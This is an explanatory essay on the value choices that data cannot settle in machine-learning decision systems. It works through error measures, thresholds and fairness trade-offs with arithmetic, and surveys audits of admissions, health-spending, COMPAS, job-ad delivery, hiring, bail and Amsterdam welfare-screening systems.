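Scientists who use machine learning also have to decide what their epistemic values mean. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* gives the example of measuring how well a program finds tumours. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are tumours, and recall is the share of real tumours that the program flags. A common measure, the F-score, combines precision P and recall R as

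F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R),

where a smaller β gives more weight to precision. Suppose one program has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.45, and another has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9. With β at 1, the second program wins by 0.72 to 0.60. With β at 0.5, the first wins by 0.75 to 0.64. Both settings measure accuracy in some sense, and the choice between them depends on whether a false alarm or a missed tumour is worse.

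Epistemic values can also conflict. Researchers who want medical data that represent the whole population may need records from a poorly served area, and those records may be full of gaps. They then have to decide whether unrepresentative or incomplete data would be worse.

The influence also runs from methods to values. Ratti and Russo argue that scientific concepts and methods can promote values that the scientists who chose them didn't have in mind. In cancer research, for instance, biologists have traditionally wanted to explain, step by step, how a disease works. Learning programs with huge numbers of variables are good at sorting tumours into types, but *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* argues that biologists can't turn them into such explanations. A laboratory that adopts these programs is therefore likely to put more effort into classification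 and prediction, even if nobody there decided that explanation mattered less.

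## What the mathematics shows about choices the data cannot settle

Johnson and Sterkenburg agree that engineers must still make choices even when they have data and a sound method. Arithmetic can show where some of these choices arise and how much depends on them. A computer can find the best answer once somebody has defined "best", but it can't get that definition from the data.

### How to measure an error

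Suppose a home-care agency has records of five clients who looked alike on paper but turned out to need 2, 2, 3, 3 and 20 hours of care a week. A sixth client with the same description applies, and the agency wants a program to predict how many hours she will need. No single number matches all five records, so the program picks the one with the smallest total error, and its builders have to decide how to measure that error.

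| Prediction | Sum of squared errors | Sum of absolute errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 291 | 19 |
| 6 hours | 246 | 28 |

The program will predict 6 hours if it minimises squared error and 3 if it minimises absolute error, and each is the best single prediction by its own measure. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones, so the client who needed 20 hours pulls the prediction up to the mean. With absolute error, raising the prediction by an hour adds an hour of error for every client below it and removes an hour for every client above it, so the best prediction is the median, or middle value. It would still be 3 if that client had needed 100 hours instead of 20.

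An agency deciding how many carers to employ should use the mean, because five clients at 6 hours each make up the 30 hours they needed. If it planned for the median of 3 hours each, it would have half the staff it needed. But a family asking what is typical would learn more from the median, since four of the five clients needed 3 hours or less. Both measures treat an hour too few as no worse than an hour too many. If the agency thinks an hour too few is more than four times as bad, its best single prediction is 20 hours.

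*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) concludes that forecasters need to know in advance either the error measure or the quantity they should report, such as the mean. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) adds that judging reported means by absolute error is incoherent, because a forecaster who had known about that measure would have reported the median. Engineers often choose squared error because it is easy to minimise. This is harmless when both measures lead to similar predictions, but for records as lopsided as the agency's, using squared error instead of absolute error doubles the prediction.

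### Where to set the threshold

Many programs have to support a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to send a caseworker after a call to the child-abuse hotline that O'Neil described for Cato Unbound. Let p be the probability that a call concerns real abuse, F the cost of a needless visit and M the cost of a missed case. A visit costs (1 − p)F on average, because it is needless with probability 1 − p. Staying away costs pM on average. The visit is the better choice when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which is the same as

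p > F / (F + M).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version that also allows for costs when the decision is right. Both versions depend only on the relative sizes of the costs, so the county doesn't need to put a dollar value on a missed case.

Suppose the hotline receives 1,000 calls, each about one child. The program gives 100 calls a probability of 0.6, another 300 a probability of 0.2 and the remaining 600 a probability of 0.05. If these probabilities are accurate, the groups contain 60, 60 and 30 real cases, 150 in all. The threshold for a visit is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, if a missed case counts nine times as much as a needless visit, and 0.5 if they count the same.

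| | Missed case counts nine times as much | Both mistakes count the same |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Homes visited | 400 | 100 |
| Real cases found | 120 | 60 |
| Needless visits | 280 | 40 |
| Missed cases | 30 | 90 |

The program's estimates are the same in both columns. Lowering the threshold finds 60 more abused children but adds 240 needless visits, or four for every extra child. The county has to decide whether that is worth it, but it doesn't need to agree on exactly how many needless visits it would accept to find one more child. Any number between 4 and 19 puts the threshold between 0.05 and 0.2, which sends caseworkers to the same 400 homes.

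Medical researchers also use the formula in reverse. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Another man might wait until his risk reached 40%, even if the two agreed on all the medical facts.

Stating the costs correctly takes some care. Elkan found a mistake in the cost table for the German loan data that scikit-learn uses in its example. The table lists a cost of 1 for refusing a good borrower and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal. The mistake distorts the bank's total costs, but correcting it leaves the threshold at one sixth.

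A limited budget can also determine the threshold, as it might for a lender. If the county can afford only 250 visits, it will visit the 100 homes with the highest score and 150 of the 300 with the next highest. It will find 90 real cases, miss 60 and make 160 needless visits. Somebody still decided how many caseworkers to hire, and the scores can't be used to choose which 150 of the 300 homes to visit, because they are all the same.

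An organisation still ends up with a threshold even if it never discusses how bad each kind of mistake would be. Elkan points out that standard learning methods aim for accuracy, which implicitly sets the threshold at 0.5. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that maximising accuracy amounts to minimising the harm from mistakes while assuming that both kinds are equally bad. In criminal sentencing, that would mean treating a wrongful imprisonment as no worse than a wrongful release. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at the two that weren't about healthcare.

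Accuracy can be a poor guide when real cases are rare. A county that ignored every call to the hotline would be right on 850 of the 1,000 calls, while the policy that finds 120 abused children is right on only 690. A similar problem appears in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (Washton and Toma, 2026), a study of screening for opioid misuse. Only 11.7% of the people in its survey data had misused prescription opioids, so a program that flagged nobody would have been about 88% accurate. The most accurate of the study's three models scored 86.7% and missed 61.5% of the people who had misused opioids.

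Washton and Toma had trained that model to treat a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm, but left its threshold at 0.5. They chose that ratio from a list of 1, 2, 3 and 5 while tuning the model's technical settings. Tuning can show which ratio scores best on some measure, but not how much a missed patient matters.

### Why reasonable measures of fairness conflict

A program's mistakes may also fall more heavily on one group than another. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied programs that predict reoffending. Critics and defenders of one such program, COMPAS, had used different measures of fairness. One measure is precision, the share of the people a program flags who go on to reoffend. Another is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it flags. A third is recall, or the detection rate, the share of reoffenders it flags. It seems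 reasonable to want all three to be equal across groups.

Alexandra Chouldechova showed that they usually can't be. Take a group of N people, of whom a fraction p will reoffend, which is the group's base rate. If the detection rate is d, the program correctly flags dpN people. If its precision is v, it makes (1 − v)/v wrong flags for every correct one, so it wrongly flags dpN(1 − v)/v people. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who won't reoffend gives

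false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × d.

If two groups have the same precision and detection rate, the last two terms are the same for both. If their base rates differ, their false positive rates must then differ too, unless the program makes no false positives or detects nobody. The table shows two groups with a precision of 0.8 and a detection rate of 0.6.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
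| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 75 | 30 |
| Precision | 300/375 = 0.8 | 120/150 = 0.8 |
| False positive rate | 75/500 = 15% | 30/800 = 3.75% |

Among people who won't reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. This difference can arise even if the program's designers aren't prejudiced, and they can remove it only by making something else unequal.

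They could lower the detection rate in group A. Cutting its false positive rate to 3.75% at the same precision would mean flagging only 75 of the group's 500 reoffenders instead of 300. Raising group B's false positive rate to 15% at the same precision is impossible, because 120 wrong flags would require 480 correct ones and only 200 people in the group will reoffend.

The other possibility is to let precision differ. If both groups have a detection rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 15%, the program correctly flags 120 people in group B and wrongly flags another 120, so its precision there is only 0.5. Chouldechova thinks unequal precision may sometimes be the best option. One way to allow it is to use a different threshold for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 50% and 30%, in which lowering the second group's threshold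 to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, the same as the first group's. But the program then treats people with the same score differently because of their group, which the law may forbid if the groups are races.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions:

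1. The scores are accurate within each group, so that 30% of the people in either group with a score of 0.3 reoffend. This is called calibration.
2. People who won't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
3. People who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

To prove this, let x be the average score in the second condition and y the average score in the third. Calibration implies that the scores in each group add up to the number of people in that group who reoffend. For group A, this means 500x + 500y = 500, or x + y = 1. For group B, it means 800x + 200y = 200, or 4x + y = 1. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so the program must give a score of 0 to everyone who won't reoffend and 1 to everyone who will.

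All three conditions can therefore hold only if the program predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. With equal base rates, the two equations are the same and have many solutions. The simplest is to give everyone the same score, though a judge would learn nothing from it about any particular defendant. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a program can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. They don't recommend any condition over the others.

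Choosing a different measure doesn't necessarily help. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), earlier research found that calibration, equal error rates and flagging the same proportion of each group each conflict with the other two when base rates differ.

The conflict may still be small in practice. If the base rates in the table were 50% and 45%, the false positive rates would be 15% and 12.3%. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes research in which allowing small violations made it feasible to approximately satisfy several measures, especially with more accurate models. People still have to decide how large a violation is acceptable. The paper also shows that programs that predict amounts rather than yes-or-no outcomes can sometimes satisfy similar conditions even when the groups' averages differ.

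The base rates may also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who adjust their conduct in response to the rule that classifies them. A rule can then achieve equal precision and equal error rates across groups, even when their circumstances are quite different. Chouldechova's equation still holds, but its base rates are no longer fixed in advance.

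Recorded base rates can also be wrong. Chouldechova, who calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", warns that courts observe who gets caught, not who reoffends. She cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose 40% of each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch half of reoffenders in one group and a quarter in the other. The recorded base rates will be 20% and 10%, and a program that looks fair on the records may be unfair in reality.

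### When equally accurate models flag different people

Two models that are each wrong about three people out of ten may agree about everyone, if they make the same mistakes, or disagree about six people, if their mistakes don't overlap. When they disagree, their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. Researchers call this disagreement between equally accurate models predictive multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

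Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used records from RisCanvi to measure how much such models disagree. Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Singh and Castillo built 78 simple scoring formulas with similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups, then tested the formulas on 1,881 people released in 2019. A person counted as a reoffender if they returned to prison under a new sentence within five years.

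On average, two of the formulas chosen at random made the same prediction for 91% of these people. Equally accurate formulas could have disagreed much more often, but these tended to make mistakes about the same people. Still, all 78 made the same prediction for only about 70%. For more than 500 people, most of whom had scores near the threshold, the prediction would have depended on which formula the prison service happened to choose.

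Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest score any of the formulas produces, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with the average of the scoring models they began their search with, this policy lowered the false positive rate from 43.0% to 27.8% but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. Since 29% of the people in the test reoffended, this meant about 200 fewer false positives and 77 more missed reoffenders.

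That exchange is worthwhile only if missing a reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. Chouldechova cites estimates of this ratio that range from 2.6 to more than 15, which would mean the policy does more harm than good. Singh and Castillo could reply that the estimates give too little weight to the prisoners, who are harmed by an inflated score and usually lack the information to contest it. Their policy would also miss far fewer reoffenders than the existing system, which missed 84.3% of them in the same test.

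Disagreement between models doesn't always affect the final decision. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models to score applicants to a selective American university from 1 to 10. They used the same method for both, but trained one on a single year of applications and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate, yet gave different scores to 73.2% of 19,545 applicants. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

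Among applicants whose scores differed, showing officers the higher one raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, an effect that could easily be random. But the margin of error runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points, and only about 4% of these applicants got in, so the score may still have had some influence. The officers read whole applications, and the university never used the score as a cut-off. An institution that acted on the score automatically would have passed all the disagreement between the scores on to the applicants.

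*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites evidence that disagreement between models disproportionately affects members of minority groups. Methods such as Reconcile can reduce this disagreement. Averaging the models or picking one at random would also settle each case, but Singh and Castillo object that averages are harder to interpret and that people tend to dislike random choices. Somebody has to choose among these methods, which can give the same prisoner different results.

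### Whether these are policy choices outside the algorithm

Someone who thinks algorithms are neutral could accept all these calculations and still appeal to Jeffrey's idea of reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to other people. Elkan similarly recommends that the program learn probabilities from the data as they are and that people apply the costs afterwards.

This reply works fairly well for the threshold. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers see a risk score for each call. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), guidelines strongly encourage them to investigate the cases with the highest scores. The county can change such a guideline without changing the model.

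*Omnipredictors* (2021) goes further, giving a method for training a program once and choosing the error measure later. For any measure in a broad family, a simple adjustment to the program's output makes it do almost as well as the best formula in a comparison set. Knowing everyone's true probability would work for every measure, but learning it is impossible in general. The guarantee therefore depends on which measures and formulas the designers included. It also covers only yes-or-no outcomes, so it wouldn't settle how to predict hours of care.

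Even deciding which program gives better probabilities involves a choice about how to weigh the harm from different mistakes. Flores and colleagues explain that average squared error amounts to averaging the harm from a program's mistakes over every possible threshold, weighted equally. Another common measure, log loss, gives extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

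Suppose two calls concern real abuse. One program gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.98, and another gives both 0.3. The first has the lower total squared error, 0.96 against 0.98, but the second has the lower total log loss, 2.41 against 3.93. A county that wants only the best probabilities still has to decide how serious it is to be almost certain and wrong. Flores and colleagues recommend averaging only over the range of thresholds that people might plausibly use.

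Some policy choices are also built into the score before anyone sets a threshold. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a hotline tool that predicts whether child protection workers will remove a child from home within two years, not whether anyone is abusing the child. A county that changes its threshold still relies on a prediction of what the agency will do. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites research that found the design decisions made by the Allegheny tool's developers acted as policy choices outside democratic oversight.

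The choice between equally accurate models can't wait until the county has the probabilities, because it determines them.

O'Neil would probably welcome the proposed division of labour. In her Cato Unbound essay, she says that data scientists should translate society's ethical decisions into code rather than make those decisions themselves, and that everyone should be able to take part in discussing them. Her remaining dispute with Watney is partly about whether the threshold counts as part of the algorithm.

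### How much room the theorems leave for judgement

The theorems don't show that all the available choices are equally good. Almost everyone would say that missing an abused child is worse than making a needless visit, so a threshold of 0.5 for the hotline would be hard to defend. A law or a public consultation could narrow the choice further. The theorems also give no reason to prefer human judgement. Caseworkers also have to decide how much suspicion justifies a visit, and Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem applies to risk scores however people arrive at them.

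Better information can also make the choice matter less. Suppose a legitimate new source of information lets the county divide the 300 calls with a probability of 0.2 into 60 with a probability of 0.8 and 240 with a probability of 0.05. The county would now visit the same 160 homes whether it set the threshold at 0.1 or 0.5, finding 108 of the 150 real cases and making 52 needless visits. People who count a missed case nine times as heavily as a needless visit and people who count them equally would both prefer this program to the old one, and they would no longer disagree about which families to visit.

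## Measurements of scoring and ranking systems in use

An audit of an algorithm measures one system's effects on the people it scored. Some auditors can read the program, or change one fact about an applicant and see how the score moves. Others have only the results, so they may find that fewer women than men see a job advertisement but not learn why. Most famous audits date from before 2025, and some of the systems they covered have since changed or gone out of use.

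### An admissions program that imitated its selectors

In the 1970s, Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to do the first screening of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school had about 2,500 applicants a year and rejected three quarters of them on the written form alone. About 70% of those it interviewed got an offer, so the first screening mattered most. Franglen mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped a program would treat applicants more consistently than his colleagues. By 1982, the program was doing all the initial screening.

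Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls an informal test from late 1986, when he was a senior lecturer. He asked an administrator who was entering applications to mark one applicant as male and Caucasian, which produced a score of 19. Marking the same applicant as female and non-Caucasian produced a score of 37. Low scores were better, so the first version of the applicant would get an interview and the second would not. IEEE Spectrum reports that a non-European name could add 15 points to an applicant's score and that being a woman added three on average. Together these equal the 18-point difference Collier saw.

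Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke alerted the Commission for Racial Equality. The Commission's inquiry, published as *Medical school admissions* (1988), found the school guilty of discrimination and estimated that as many as 60 applicants a year might have lost an interview because of their race or sex. Hansard's *st georges medical school* (1988) records a minister telling Parliament that the school accepted the allegations.

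Franglen wrote the rules of the St George's program himself, using past decisions to work them out and check them. *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial that Lowry and Macpherson published in the British Medical Journal in 1988, at the time of the inquiry, explains that he analysed how the staff made their choices, wrote the program, and then modified it until its gradings had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's. Later writers often treat the case as an early example of a computer learning from biased data. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, for instance, describes the school's old admission files as the program's training data. The difference matters because a fitting procedure can pick up a prejudice without anyone noticing, whereas somebody had to put a penalty for foreign names into this program.

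Lowry and Macpherson concluded that the program merely reflected a bias the school already had. The program's close match with the panel makes this likely but doesn't prove it. Disagreement about even 5% of 2,000 applicants would involve 100 people, more than the 60 the inquiry thought the bias had affected. The program could therefore have been somewhat more or less biased than the panel and still have passed Franglen's test.

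The school's overall figures did not reveal a problem. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, explains that this was partly because people the program had marked down were getting in through clearing, the late round in which universities fill their remaining places after the exam results. Among non-Caucasian students, 37% had got in this way, compared with 11% of Caucasian students.

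The program also made the discrimination unusually easy to prove. IEEE Spectrum argues that other British universities discriminated too, and that St George's was caught only because its prejudices were in a computer program.

### Medical spending in place of medical need

Many American health systems offer extra care to patients with complex needs and, because places are limited, use commercial software to decide who should get it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores from one widely used program with the health records of nearly 50,000 patients at a large hospital. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. At the score where the software automatically recommended a patient for extra care, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8.

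The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and hospitals used the prediction as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. Suppose two patients have the same five chronic illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and will cost $12,000 next year, while the other struggles to get appointments and will cost $7,000. A program that predicts both figures perfectly will still rank the first patient higher. Black patients were more often in the second patient's position. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those the program selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

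An auditor who checked only the program's accuracy would have missed this, because it predicted costs equally well for both races, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out. When New York's regulators told UnitedHealth Group, which owned the program, to show that it wasn't discriminatory or stop using it, the company defended it by saying that the researchers had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. The company also said that the score was only one of many pieces of information, as Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports.

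Both sides could be right about the numbers. On Phillips-Brown's definition, the program may have been close to neutral with respect to predicting cost, a reasonable aim for an insurer drawing up a budget, but it was far from neutral with respect to finding the sickest patients, which was what the hospitals used it for. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, the racial gap in illness at a given score shrank by 84%.

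Later researchers found further complications in the same data. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) reports that spending tracked illness more or less closely depending on whether patients were already receiving the extra care. Closer supervision may lead to more treatment, and so to higher bills for equally sick people. But the hospital hadn't enrolled patients at random, so some unrecorded difference between them could also be the cause. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) compares simple and complex models that predict cost, and shows that which facts about a patient a model uses also affects who gets a place. Adding facts can do harm, because a fact that helps predict spending may be a poor guide to illness.

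### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016, the American news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Its reporters obtained the scores of several thousand people arrested in 2013 and 2014 and checked which of them faced new charges within two years. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
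|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Faced new charges within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Non-reoffenders with a medium or high score | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Reoffenders with a low score | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| People with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica emphasised the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have had a medium or high score, and white reoffenders were much more likely than Black ones to have had a low score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied by pointing to the last row. Among people with a medium or high score, about the same proportion of each race went on to reoffend, so a judge could read the score the same way for everyone.

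Chouldechova proved that these measures conflict when reoffending rates differ, and her equation can show how much of the gap comes from that conflict. If COMPAS had been as precise for white defendants as for Black ones, and had detected the same share of reoffenders in both groups, its false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27.5%. Most of the gap between that and the 44.9% rate for Black defendants would remain. This partly defends Northpointe's engineers, but it relies on recorded reoffending rates, which heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods may have inflated. It also doesn't help a Black defendant who would not have reoffended, because he has reason to care about his chance of being wrongly flagged, whatever the score means to the judge.

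In 2019, the economist Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake makes COMPAS look more precise than it was but hardly changes the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### How an advertisement for everyone reaches mostly men

The auction that decides which advertisement each person sees can skew the delivery of job advertisements against women, although nobody wrote a penalty for women into the software. This can happen even when the advertiser asked for an audience of both sexes.

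Suppose a garage offers $1 for each click on a job ad for mechanics. From past behaviour, the platform estimates that 2% of men and 1% of women who see the ad will click on it. Showing the ad is then worth an average of 2 cents for a man and 1 cent for a woman. If a shoe company offers 1.5 cents to reach anyone, the garage outbids it only for men. No women see the job ad, even though the platform estimates that they are half as likely as men to click on it. Real auctions have many more bidders, so the split is rarely this complete.

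Differences in advertising costs can lead software to show a job advertisement to more men than women. In 2019, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker published a test of an advertisement for careers in science and technology, which they had run in 191 countries and aimed equally at men and women. Over 20% more men than women saw it, although women who saw it were more likely than men to click. Lambrecht and Tucker attributed the difference to other advertisers paying more to reach young women. Software that tries to get the most views for the money therefore buys more views by men.

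In 2019, Muhammad Ali and colleagues bought Facebook advertisements for different jobs with the same target audience and budget. Some advertisements for timber jobs were shown to an audience that was 90% male, while some for supermarket cashiers were shown to one that was 85% female. The researchers then made the pictures in some advertisements almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still detect the image. Delivery remained skewed, which points to Facebook's own predictions about who would be interested as the cause, since users couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see.

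In 2021, Basileal Imana and colleagues tested whether Facebook's software was only matching people with jobs they were qualified for. They used ads for pairs of jobs that required the same qualifications, at companies with different proportions of men and women. Facebook's delivery of the ads still followed the gender makeup of the existing workforces. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) summarises the result as showing that a platform can reproduce an occupation's gender pattern whatever audience the advertiser chooses.

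The campaign group Global Witness found similar patterns in Britain in 2021. Men made up 96% of the people who saw its Facebook advertisement for mechanics, and women made up 95% of those who saw its advertisement for nursery nurses. The group later ran tests in other countries, and complaints followed in the Netherlands and France. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta, Facebook's owner, had discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements. In October 2025, the Défenseur des droits, the French equality body, found that Facebook's system for showing them discriminated indirectly. Meta disagreed with the French decision, and neither body can force it to comply.

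Under European law, a practice is indirect discrimination if it appears neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. A complainant doesn't have to prove a motive, so audits are useful because they measure effects. Audits can't establish what anyone at Meta wanted or knew. Evidence of what people knew has to come from other sources, such as the internal memo that Collier quotes in the case of St George's. The school said it had not known that its program took account of race, but according to the memo, an administrator had raised the problem in 1984 and his manager had told him to keep it confidential.

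Even if nobody intended the skew, somebody decided to keep optimising for clicks or cost after learning about it. Meta can also adjust who sees an advertisement. In 2022, it settled an American case about housing advertisements by agreeing to make the audience that sees each one more like the audience eligible to see it, and it later said it would do the same for job advertisements in the United States.

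### Equal totals in Barcelona

Software is usually only one part of a hiring process. Galdón-Clavell, who works for the auditing firm Eticas, examined the whole process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment service. An analyst turns an employer's vacancy into search terms, a commercial platform called TalentClue returns a list of candidates, and the analyst picks a shortlist for the employer. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022.

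Men and women did equally well overall, but as at St George's, the overall result hid problems within smaller groups. Galdón-Clavell divided each group's shortlisting rate by that of the most successful group. American guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The ratio was 0.786 for women in jobs with middling salaries and 0.77 for women aged 46 to 55. The records included no one older than that, although people aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force.

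The audit doesn't show how much of this the software caused. TalentClue's owner didn't disclose how it ranks people, even to Barcelona Activa, and the analysts kept no record of their search terms. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications and experience, so some of the differences might reflect who was suited to which job. Nearly a quarter of the records didn't include the candidate's gender. The gender gap in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of either year alone would have been misleading about the other.

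Published audits may also give too favourable a picture. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Galdón-Clavell cites 2024 research that found that only 5% of the employers covered had posted a report, and that 96% of the published audits showed passing ratios. Employers with bad results had a reason not to publish them, though the low number of reports may also mean that many employers ignored the law or thought it didn't apply to them.

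### Programs compared with judges

A biased program may still be better than the people it replaces. Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the medical-spending study, also helped produce some of the best evidence for this. In 2018, he, Jon Kleinberg and three other researchers published a comparison of a machine-learning program with the New York City judges who decide which defendants to release before trial. The study used records of about 758,000 defendants from 2008 to 2013.

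The main difficulty is that nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have turned up for trial if released. The researchers got round this by using differences between judges. Cases reach judges more or less by chance, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, and whose later conduct they knew. They had the program pick the riskiest of these for jail until it was jailing as many people as a stricter judge would, then compared its choices with that judge's.

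Judges had released almost half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those then failed to appear in court. The researchers estimated that the program could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. It could achieve either result while also reducing racial disparities.

These are estimates of what would have happened if the program had replaced the judges, which it never did. The comparison also suits the program because New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, and few decisions have such a precise aim. In a state where judges must also consider public safety, a program that predicted only missed hearings would cover only part of the decision.

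Other tools have done less well. COMPAS predicted correctly for 65% of the defendants in ProPublica's data, and Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that groups of untrained volunteers did about as well after reading a short description of each defendant. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw a simple risk tool's recommendations in some cases but not in others. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues reported in 2025 that the recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that letting the tool decide alone would have made them worse. This doesn't contradict the New York study, which used a far more elaborate program and different judges, but it does mean that the claim that algorithms beat judges is too general.

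Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied an American city where judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Banning overrides would therefore improve decisions for most judges, but the court would lose the better decisions made by the other 10%.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare check

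Amsterdam tried from the start to build a fair program for screening welfare applications, and it let outsiders examine the attempt. The city's caseworkers review each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a program meant to do the first screening with fewer investigations and less bias. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, which three news organisations investigated together.

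Smart Check used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city also avoided postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. It chose a model whose workings people can inspect and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It consulted experts and a council of welfare recipients and their advocates. They persuaded it to drop some of the facts it had planned to use but still opposed the project, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

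The first version was biased against people without Dutch nationality on most measures. The figures in the table come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
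| Share of flagged applicants who were blameless | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the last measure, Dutch applicants fared worse. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. To equalise it, the data scientists trained the model with less weight on past cases in which someone with a non-Western nationality had made a serious error, and more weight on cases in which such a person had done nothing wrong. They did the reverse for people with Western nationalities. The gap between the two nationality groups almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

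In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the revised program, this time with real consequences. The program flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than others. In November, the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot.

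Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed the excess of investigations by raising the threshold. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the program greatly overestimated the amount of wrongdoing. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance because there were so few applications. Lighthouse Reports also depended on the city to run its tests, because privacy law kept the individual records secret, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

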